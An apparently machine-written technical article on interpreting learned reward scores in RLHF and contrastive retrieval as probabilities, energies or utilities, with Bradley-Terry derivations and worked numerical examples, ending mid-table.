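# Reward scores as probabilities, energies or utilities

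## What are the three ways to read a learned reward score?

A learned reward is a number that a machine-learning model assigns to a response, a document or a course of action, with higher numbers for better candidates. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to score answers as part of a classifier that predicts which one they picked. Developers then train the assistant to maximize that score. Researchers read the score as a probability, an energy or a utility, and the arithmetic they can do with it depends on the reading.

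### Prompts, policies and scores

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy usually picks one action after another and each action changes the situation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a language model's whole response normally counts as a single action, and the episode ends there because the response does not determine the next prompt.

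A reward model is trained on human or machine judgements to score responses to a prompt. Engineers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs one real number. This number is the raw score, not yet interpreted as a measure of anything.

Training a reward model is a matter of classification, and the natural scale for classification is log-odds. If a statement has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds 0, a 99% chance 4.60 and a 1% chance −4.60. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), converts log-odds z back into a probability. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about human choice that the next section examines. If r(i) is the score of response i, it puts the chance that a judge prefers i to j at

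P(i beats j) = sigmoid(r(i) − r(j)).

The training loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the judge chose. The loss on a pair is about 0.01 if that probability was 99% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

Cross-entropy is closely related to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from a distribution Q. The KL divergence is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, uses the standard identity that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true distribution, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's predictions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this identity to reward models. Training moves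 the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates observed among human judges, and any set of scores that reproduces those rates fits perfectly, whether or not the scores are useful for other purposes. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls this an objective mismatch, because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but care about the quality of the resulting policy.

### The offset ambiguity

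When there are more than two candidates, a softmax converts their scores into probabilities. It gives candidate i the share exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j)), where the sum runs over all the candidates. (With two candidates this is the sigmoid of the score difference again.) Adding the same amount c to every score has no effect:

exp(r(i) + c) / Σ exp(r(j) + c) = exp(c) exp(r(i)) / (exp(c) Σ exp(r(j)))

= exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j)).

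The constant c can also differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the Bradley-Terry model unchanged. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore determine the differences between their scores, but not the overall level. If an answer about tax law scores 7 and a poem scores 3, that is no evidence that the tax answer is better.

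This ambiguity remains in the later stages of training. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) shows that shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the context also leaves the policy unchanged when the reward is optimized with a KL penalty. Removing the ambiguity requires an anchor, a fixed comparison point. Wang and colleagues choose a reference answer for each prompt and subtract its score from those of the other answers. Some reward models have a built-in anchor. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions individually labelled as correct or incorrect. The sigmoid of a solution's score is the estimated probability that it is correct, which in effect fixes the score of the class "incorrect" at zero.

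### A running example

Suppose a language model has only three possible responses to some prompt. The reference policy, the model before anyone optimizes it against the scores, gives response A nine times in ten. Each response's score is the log-odds that it would beat a fixed reference answer, so the reference answer scores 0.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Chance of beating the reference answer | Score (log-odds) |
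|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 99% | 4.60 |
| C | 0.01 | 99.9% | 6.91 |

The win rates of B and C come from an example in Wang and colleagues; the other inputs are invented. C scores 2.3 units above B, half the distance from A to B. But the step from A to B raises the win rate from 50% to about 99%, while the step from B to C adds only 0.9 of a percentage point. In a hundred comparisons with the reference answer, B would lose about once and C most likely never, so their win rates would be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues add that if the reference answer is already good, a person would find little difference between two such responses. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless implies that judges who saw B and C side by side would pick C about 91% of the time. Whether real judges would do so has to be tested, because near-perfect win rates against a third answer are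 only weak evidence.

Developers seldom maximize the score alone. The usual target is the KL-regularized objective,

expected score − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

in which the expectation runs over responses drawn from the policy, and beta is the weight on departing from the reference policy. Lambert notes that a larger beta keeps the model closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. According to Fan, the same objective serves whether the rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness.

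A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has an expected score of 2.53, compared with 0.48 for the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.53. When beta is 1, switching from the reference policy to this one raises the objective from 0.48 to 2.00. When beta is 5, switching lowers the objective to −0.14, so the reference policy does better. We can calculate these values without deciding what the score means, but we need to decide that to judge whether the result is desirable.

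### Probability, energy, utility

Reading a score as a probability means treating it as a measure of how likely a hypothesis, a statement that can be true or false, is to be true. This reading requires a specific hypothesis, which in the table is "this response would beat the reference answer". Without an anchor, only the difference between two scores can be read as log-odds.

The probability reading permits adding up independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after an observation equal the log-odds before it plus the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. An observation that is ten times more probable if the hypothesis is true adds 2.30. Starting from an even chance, two such observations bring the log-odds almost exactly to B's score, where the hypothesis is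 already close to certain, and a third brings them to C's. This assumes that the observations are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Log-odds can be added this way only for evidence about one hypothesis. Wang and colleagues give a case where adding them across several hypotheses goes wrong. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The log-odds sum to 4.39 for both responses. But if the judgements on the two properties are independent, the chance of winning on both is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second. Scoring the chance of winning on both requires adding log-probabilities instead. Another version of the probability reading uses no logarithm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence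 Algorithms* (2026) assumes a reward equal to the probability that a response is acceptable. If acceptable means beating the reference answer, B and C score 0.99 and 0.999, so there is no longer a large gap between them.

The energy reading, whose name comes from physics, treats a score as a measure of how often a response should occur relative to the others. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) define an energy-based model as a distribution whose density at x is exp(−E(x))/Z, where E is the energy and the normalizer Z is the total of exp(−E) over everything that could occur. Plausible or desirable configurations have low energy. Rewards have the opposite sign, so a score r contributes a weight of exp(r). Dividing the weights by their total gives a distribution. The weights of A, B and C are 1, 99 and 999, which normalize to 0.1%, 9.0% and 90.9%. For real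 language models, Z can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible text, but the ratio of two weights doesn't depend on Z. C should therefore occur about ten times as often as B, unless there is a KL penalty, in which case the ratio also depends on the reference probabilities. Adding a constant to every energy rescales the weights and Z by the same factor, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes, so the offset ambiguity doesn't change the distribution.

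An energy specifies frequencies, so C need not be ten times as good as B, or even noticeably better. Dai and Du add energies to combine requirements, such as a plausible path for a robot and a given destination, which multiplies the weights. This constructs a target distribution without assuming that the terms are independent evidence about some fact.

A utility measures how good an outcome is, on a scale where averages weighted by probability are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It uses the choice of whether to take an umbrella to show why ranking the outcomes is not enough. There is a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands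 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The only changes guaranteed to preserve the advice are positive linear ones, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant. A companion article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that preferences over lotteries that satisfy certain axioms determine a utility function up to such changes.

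The same flip occurs in the running example. Compare a policy that always gives B with one that gives C 70% of the time and A 30% of the time. The mixture is better if the log-odds are utilities, with an expected score of 4.84 against 4.60, but much worse if the utility is the chance of beating the reference answer, at 85% against 99%. Both scales rank A, B and C in the same order. The first term of the KL-regularized objective is this kind of average, so anyone who puts raw log-odds into it and treats the result as a measure of value is committed to valuing the mixture above B.

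Researchers describe reward scores in different ways. In one chapter of the *RLHF Book*, Lambert writes that reward models for language output a probability that a text is "of high quality", while the book's glossary, *Definitions*, describes a reward as a number for the desirability of an action or state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the reward model as a binary logit model, the economist's standard tool for modelling choice, with a latent utility behind the choices. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) prefer to treat the reward as evidence that updates a prior, which is the original language model. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on reinforcement learning, reports that most practitioners think reward encodes relative utilities. It argues that this view is usually inappropriate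 because in many set-ups reward works by reinforcing certain computations inside the model.

### Two kinds of hypothesis

The word "probability" is also ambiguous here because the table's hypothesis, that this response would win against the reference answer, doesn't specify who is judging. The economics survey warns that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral human preference. The pooled score depends on how the comparisons were sampled, the label model and the loss function.

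Another kind of hypothesis is that a given reward function is the right one among all those that could have produced the comparisons. Response A's 50% might rest on a thousand comparisons that split evenly, or it might be a guess about a kind of text that no judge has ever rated. The score is 0 in both cases, but further comparisons would barely change the 50% in the first and could move it anywhere in the second. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, object that standard reward models give one number per response and have no principled notion of uncertainty. They propose a distribution over reward values instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes single deterministic scores, and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* proposes a reward model that signals more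 uncertainty the further a response lies from the training data.

When more than one reward function is credible, a response's chance of winning is the average of its win probabilities under each, weighted by how credible each function is. Suppose two reward functions are equally credible, and C's log-odds of beating the reference answer are 6.91 under one and 0 under the other. The chance that C wins is the average of 99.9% and 50%, or about 75%. Averaging the scores first gives 3.45, and the sigmoid of 3.45 is 97%, which is too high.

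## What does a reward model trained on comparisons estimate, and is it a utility?

The Bradley-Terry model descends from psychology. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed measuring sensations and attitudes by asking people to compare two items at a time. In his model, the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around the item's true position, and the judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. Judges split over items that lie close together and nearly always agree about items far apart, so the share of wins indicates distance. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula, in which each item has a positive strength s, and i beats j with probability s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)). In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same kind of rule for choices among any number of options by assuming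 that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on the other options available.

Reward models use this formula in a different notation. Lambert writes each strength as exp(r), which turns Bradley and Terry's ratio into the sigmoid of the difference between two scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the formula's use in RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who justified it by Luce's rule. It also shows that Thurstone's model gives exactly Bradley and Terry's win probabilities if the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one.

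### Training as classification

For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the training loss is

−log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l)),

which amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The two classes are "the first response wins" and "the second response wins". Suppose judges choose i over j a fraction q of the time, and let d be the score difference r(i) − r(j). As d grows, the average loss changes at the rate sigmoid(d) − q, so training settles at d = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning.

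This assumes many comparisons of the same pair, which reward models rarely get. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole language models. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 matches per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one match, so q is 0 or 1, and no finite gap minimizes the loss on that pair alone. The gap stays finite because the same network must also fit thousands of other pairs, and because developers regularize it or stop training early. A response's score is therefore a prediction from its features, based on how judges treated similar responses.

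If a judge picks the best of K responses instead of the better of two, the loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen response's softmax probability. For a full ranking, the Plackett-Luce model assumes that the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The ranking's probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices. In the running example, where A, B and C have strengths 1, 99 and 999, the ranking C, B, A has probability 999/1,099 × 99/100, or 90%.

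Luce's assumption can give inaccurate predictions when candidates resemble each other. In a choice between B and C, adding a paraphrase of C with the same score cuts B's predicted share from 9.0% to 4.7%. But a judge who cares only about content would treat the two versions of C as one option and pick B as often as before.

### Scoring one response at a time

Verifiers, such as the outcome reward models of the previous section, estimate the chance that a single answer is correct. Whether it is correct does not depend on who is judging. If a verifier gives a solution a 60% chance of being correct, the 60% reflects incomplete information, and anyone who checks the solution thoroughly can replace it with 0 or 100%. When a Bradley-Terry model gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred to another, the 60% may instead reflect disagreement among judges, with 60 in 100 preferring that response,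 and further checking would not remove it.

A verifier's output is also easier to turn into a utility. If only correctness matters, we can assign a utility of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. The expected utility of giving an answer is then its probability of being correct, not the verifier's raw log-odds. If some wrong answers do more harm than others, that probability is no longer enough to determine the expected utility.

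Ratings are another pointwise method. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each response on a five-point scale and then compare the same responses in pairs. This allowed the first comparison of rating-based and Bradley-Terry reward models on matched data. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model 91.5%. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the rating model and gave more weight to strong preferences reached 93.7%. These differences are small, and neither format has a clear advantage for ranking. Comparisons did pick up distinctions that ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5%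 of cases.

The same project shows how data cleaning can remove evidence of what a Bradley-Terry model is supposed to estimate. The researchers dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and then the 22% of samples on which the average preference rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. But a Bradley-Terry model uses split verdicts to learn that the gap between two responses' scores is small. The researchers also excluded answers that neither response was valid, which were the only part of the comparisons that bore on absolute quality.

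### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs accurate win probabilities. If the scores are used only to find the best response, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward works equally well. The learned score then only has to put any two responses in the same order as the true reward, a requirement they call order consistency. Assuming that judges make more mistakes when two responses are close in true value, they prove that if the judges are accurate enough, a model that agrees with nearly all the noisy labels also orders nearly all pairs correctly.

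The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to achieve this. A simpler proposal is to split each pair, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train any standard classifier on the individual responses. The classifier's logit serves as the reward and estimates the log-odds that a response wins against a randomly drawn opponent. Like a verifier, the classifier scores each response on its own, but it still predicts whether the response would win a comparison.

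The experiments consisted of more than 12,000 runs. They used three small open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They varied the method of sampling pairs, the number of labels (from 5,000 to 40,000) and the label error rate (from 5% to 38%), and repeated each setting with five random seeds. An existing "golden" reward model replaced human judges. The test was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes 500 responses, the learned reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the golden model scores that response.

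The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier. But the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar.

Best-of-N selection is the most favourable test for order consistency because it uses only the order of the scores. A policy trained on the KL-regularized objective maximizes an average score, which also depends on the gaps between scores, as the choice between B and a mixture of C and A showed. The simulated judges also shared one true reward and differed only in their random errors, so the runs don't cover cases where people want different things.

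### How often and how much

A win rate measures how often judges prefer a response, whereas a utility has to measure how much better it is. Suppose all judges slightly prefer response X to a reference answer, while 60% strongly prefer response Y to the reference answer and 40% slightly prefer the reference answer to Y. If a slight preference is worth 1 unit and a strong one 10, the average gain over the reference answer is 1 for X and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 for Y. But X wins every comparison with the reference answer, so its log-odds of winning are infinite, while Y's are 0.41.

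*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that nearly every judge would choose. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both win almost 100% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally important. Training has to trade off improvements like these against each other. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

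No algorithm can always find the best model from data that record only which response is better. Suppose one model is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce the same dataset, so any algorithm would return the same model to both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. This proof assumes that the recorded preferences contain no errors. If they do contain errors, those errors might reveal how strong each preference is.

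This is the random-utility defence of reward models. A judge perceives the value of a response as its mean utility u plus noise, and the noise is drawn afresh for each response. If the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution with scale b, then

P(i beats j) = sigmoid((u(i) − u(j))/b).

The fitted score is u/b, the mean utility u divided by the noise scale b. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader model that gives each response a distribution of possible quality. On this account, how often a response is preferred is evidence of how strongly it is preferred, because noise reverses a large difference in utility less often than a small one.

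### Unequal noise, mixed populations and cycles

The defence holds only if the noise is the same for every comparison, because the score gap is the difference in value divided by the noise scale. If fixing a spelling error is worth 1 unit and judges perceive its value with a noise scale of 0.2, the score gap is 5 and the win rate is 99.3%. If correcting the medical advice is worth 100 units and the noise scale is 20, the gap and the win rate are the same. Judges may well be more uncertain about medical questions than about spelling.

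*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which criterion the judge applied. It shows that if the variation due to hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the learned scores rank responses by mean utility. This variation need not follow a Gumbel distribution, but the spacing of the scores still depends on the distribution's shape.

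Without that condition, preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other candidates. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. Sun and colleagues' classifier estimates essentially the same quantity when opponents are drawn at random, so under these assumptions the two methods should rank responses in the same order.

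The Borda count, or average win rate, explains why X scores higher than Y. X always beats the reference answer, but only 40% of people prefer X to Y, so its average win rate is 70%. Y beats each of its two rivals 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these win rates gives scores of 1.55 for X, 1.24 for Y and 0 for the reference answer. The model predicts that X beats Y 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Y gets the lower score even though it has the higher mean utility and most people prefer it to X. The scores also depend on how often the judges see each pair. With the same preferences, Y gets the higher score if the judges compare X with Y more than twice as often as they compare either one with the reference answer.

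Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test of unequal noise. Each option had a mean utility between 0 and 1. Options with a mean below 0.8 were always worth exactly that mean, while the rest were worth either twice their mean or nothing, with equal chances. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is the share of random comparisons an option wins. An option worth 0.79 wins about 89% of them, while an option worth 1 on average wins only 55%.

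Their example of a mixed population is the users of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot leave it out, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority. The researchers prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, because even unlimited comparisons do not determine the order of mean utilities when the context is hidden.

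A related effect appears in real data. A reward model trained only on judgements of harmlessness scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained on helpfulness judgements, and 25.1% for one trained on both kinds without labels showing which criterion the annotators had used for each comparison.

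The Borda count is defensible as a voting rule, although a high count does not imply a high average benefit. It equals a response's average percentile among the alternatives as each judge values them, so nobody gains influence merely by feeling more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences, however.

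A majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each judge is consistent, and then no set of scores can describe them. Suppose three judges rank three poems from best to worst, the first judge as 1, 2, 3, the second as 2, 3, 1 and the third as 3, 1, 2. Two of the three judges prefer poem 1 to poem 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs equally has to give the poems the same score and predict even chances for each pair.

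### Asking for the strength of a preference

In many newer datasets, judges rate how much better one response is, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers have usually trained on these labels by adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a larger margin from the score difference when the preference was stronger. Other projects multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference or replaced the label with a probability such as 85%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers have to choose these numbers by hand and do not derive them from a model of how people use the labels.

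Their alternative is ordinal regression, which learns the boundaries between labels together with the scores. If the boundary between "slightly better" and "better" is 1.5 and the score difference is 2, the chance that a judge says "better" or something stronger is sigmoid(0.5), or 62%. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their main version had the best average in seven of the twelve cases, and in the others one of the older adjustments or another of their variants did better. In one of these settings it made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. The average score gap on the errors also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50, but this is weaker evidence than the lower error count because the gap depends on the units of each model's scores. The penalty that keeps the learned boundaries from growing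 without limit also affects those units.

People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, so response times can also be used to infer preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each judge's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model with a Plackett-Luce loss so that its score differences follow that ranking. An anchor fixed at 0 comes last in every ranking, which pushes the score differences above 0, so the winner scores higher than the loser.

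In simulations with known utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the true and the learned sizes of utility differences. When judges made no errors, it was 0.67 for their method and 0.53 for Bradley-Terry. In a noisier simulation based on a psychological model of decision time, it was 0.56 for their method and 0.50 for Bradley-Terry. When judges made no errors, the better item always won, so win rates contained no information about strength of preference. The Bradley-Terry model must have learned something about strength from how utility depended on features that the items shared. Ordinary reward scores can therefore carry partial information about strength, although they warn that this information is indirect and can be unreliable.

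Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference in money. Five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. Each judgement took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The amounts were more tightly concentrated than the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum take Bradley-Terry to imply. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. This is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen any amounts, but it shows that the answers were not just noise. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a labeller whatever the improvement.

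### The von Neumann-Morgenstern test

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions under which a person's choices between gambles amount to maximizing an average utility. The person must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). Someone who prefers gamble A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C (transitivity), and must find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B (continuity). Someone who prefers A to B must still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble (independence).

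Whitfill and Slocum apply these axioms to language models, since a model is in effect a gamble over responses to each prompt. A preference between models satisfies the axioms if and only if it ranks them by their total expected reward under some reward function. That function is unique up to multiplying all rewards by the same positive number and adding a separate constant for each prompt. The arbitrary offsets in reward scores therefore don't affect the choice between models. But the multiplier has to be the same for every prompt, and Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee this because they are measured in units of the noise in the judgements, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

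The continuity axiom provides a way to test the different ways of reading the scores on a single prompt. A judge chooses between getting response B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. The value of p at which the judge is indifferent is B's utility on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1. Each reading of the scores predicts a different value of p.

| Quantity treated as utility | A | B | C | Gamble better than B when p exceeds |
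|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry's strength | 1 | 99 | 999 | 0.098 |
| Log-odds (the raw score) | 0 | 4.60 | 6.91 | 0.665 |
| Thurstone's score, with normal noise | 0 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 0.753 |
| Probability of beating the reference answer | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −0.693 | −0.010 | −0.001 | 0.987 |

All five scales rank the responses in the same order and reproduce the same win rates against the reference answer. The name "utility" doesn't help in choosing among them, because in Luce's version of the rule it refers to the strength, not its logarithm. The earlier mixture, with its 30% risk of A, had the higher average log-odds, but a developer who maximizes the average win probability will not accept even a 2% risk.

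Having judges compare B and C side by side can settle one of these disagreements, because C would beat B about 78% of the time with normal noise and about 91% with Gumbel noise. But comparisons between single responses can't distinguish among the other four scales. Suppose a judge's impression of each response is its score plus noise, and the judge picks the response with the stronger impression. If the judge's true valuation is the exponential of that impression, or any other increasing function of it, every choice between single responses stays the same, but the averages that determine the judge's choices between gambles change.

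Labels that record how strongly a judge prefers one response narrow the possible scales but don't solve the problem. Every scale in the table except Bradley and Terry's strength makes the step from A to B larger than the step from B to C, so a judge who agreed that it is larger would rule out only Bradley and Terry's. Finer comparisons of steps would rule out more scales, but a person can consider two steps equally large and still refuse a gamble with an even chance of gaining one or losing the other.

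Direct evidence has to come from choices between gambles or between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum came close in one experiment, which asked labellers to choose between two models that gave different responses to only three prompts. They then checked whether each training method would favour the model the labeller preferred. Training on stated payments did so in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Payments predicted preferences over models better than plain comparisons did, at least for differences small enough for one person to take in.

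### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner objects to the utility reading for a reason unrelated to how the scores are fitted. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes two separate claims. It predicts that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not make reward itself their main goal. It also argues that reward reinforces computations and is not a utility, whatever goals the agent ends up with. On this view, when a robot receives reward for putting away trash, the number determines the size and direction of an update to its network and does not measure how good it is that the trash is gone. Reward shaping supports this view, since engineers often add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, without valuing those steps for their own sake.

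The essay answers the objection that its prediction about goals is wrong because training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the place where the trash is, and that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. This reply does not bear on whether a score can measure value. A reward model fitted to human comparisons estimates something about those comparisons before any policy learns from it. In best-of-N selection, a program picks the response with the highest score and no policy learns from the scores, so they serve only as a criterion of choice.

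On Turner's own account, the scale of the reward matters even in reinforcement learning. A basic policy-gradient method, one of the algorithms the essay discusses, reinforces each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In the running example, if the baseline is the reference policy's average reward, a sample of C from that policy receives 1.56 times as much reinforcement as a sample of B when the rewards are log-odds, but only 1.02 times as much when they are win probabilities. Averaged over many samples, these updates follow the gradient of the expected reward, so a developer who thinks of reward only as a training signal still has to decide how much more reward C should get than B.

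## What does a matching score mean in contrastive retrieval?

Search systems learn their scores with nearly the same loss as reward models, but their rejected candidates come from a different source. In preference data, a judge compared two responses and rejected one. Training data for search often contain only queries and the documents that match them, so developers supply the wrong answers themselves, usually by drawing other documents at random. They then train the model to tell the match from the rest, which is called contrastive learning. The meaning of the score depends on how the developers drew the wrong answers.

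### Retrievers and rerankers

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two stages of a search through a large collection. A retriever converts the query and each document into separate vectors and uses their dot product as the score. A document's vector does not depend on the query, so the system can compute it in advance and search millions of documents quickly. A reranker processes the query and a document together in one network, which outputs a single score. The reranker can detect finer relations between the two texts, but it has to run once for every pair, so the system applies it only to the retriever's top candidates.

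Many rerankers are binary classifiers. *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) gives the example of MonoT5, a language model fine-tuned to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether a passage is relevant. Its score is the softmax probability of "True". Like a verifier's score, it is measured against a fixed alternative, here the class "not relevant". Retrievers are usually trained without such a class.

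### Finding the match among K candidates

The standard loss for retrievers is InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. The model receives a query q and K shuffled documents. One document comes from p(d | q), the distribution of documents that match q in the training data, and the other K − 1 come from p(d), the distribution of documents over all queries. The model must identify the match. Because the documents are shuffled, each hypothesis "candidate i is the true match" has a prior probability of 1/K.

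If candidate i is the match, it came from p(d | q) and the others came from p(d). The probability of seeing these K documents is then

[p(d(i) | q) / p(d(i))] × p(d(1)) × p(d(2)) × … × p(d(K)).

Everything after the square brackets is the same for all K hypotheses, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. If R(d) stands for the ratio p(d | q)/p(d), the probability that candidate i is the match is

R(d(i)) / Σ R(d(j)).

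The model's own answer is a softmax of its scores, exp(s(q, d(i))) / Σ exp(s(q, d(j))), and InfoNCE is the cross-entropy of that answer. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which happens when

s(q, d) = log [p(d | q) / p(d)] + c(q),

where c(q) can be any amount that depends only on the query. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove this for any K of two or more, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the ratio. Real retrievers fall short of that. Many use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors divided by a constant, which puts a ceiling on how far apart two scores can be.

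The logarithm of R is the pointwise mutual information of the query and the document. It is positive if the document matches this query more often than it matches queries in general, and zero if the query makes no difference. In Bayes' rule, it is a log likelihood ratio, the weight of the evidence that a document came from the matches rather than the background. It leaves out how common the document was to begin with.

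### Common documents and rare ones

Suppose someone asks how to reset a router, and the collection includes the three documents below. The frequencies are invented, and the offset c(q) is zero.

| Document | Share of matches over all queries | Share of matches for this query | Ratio | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General help page | 4% | 40% | 10 | 2.30 |
| Old forum post | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10 | 2.30 |
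| Router manual | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 4.61 |

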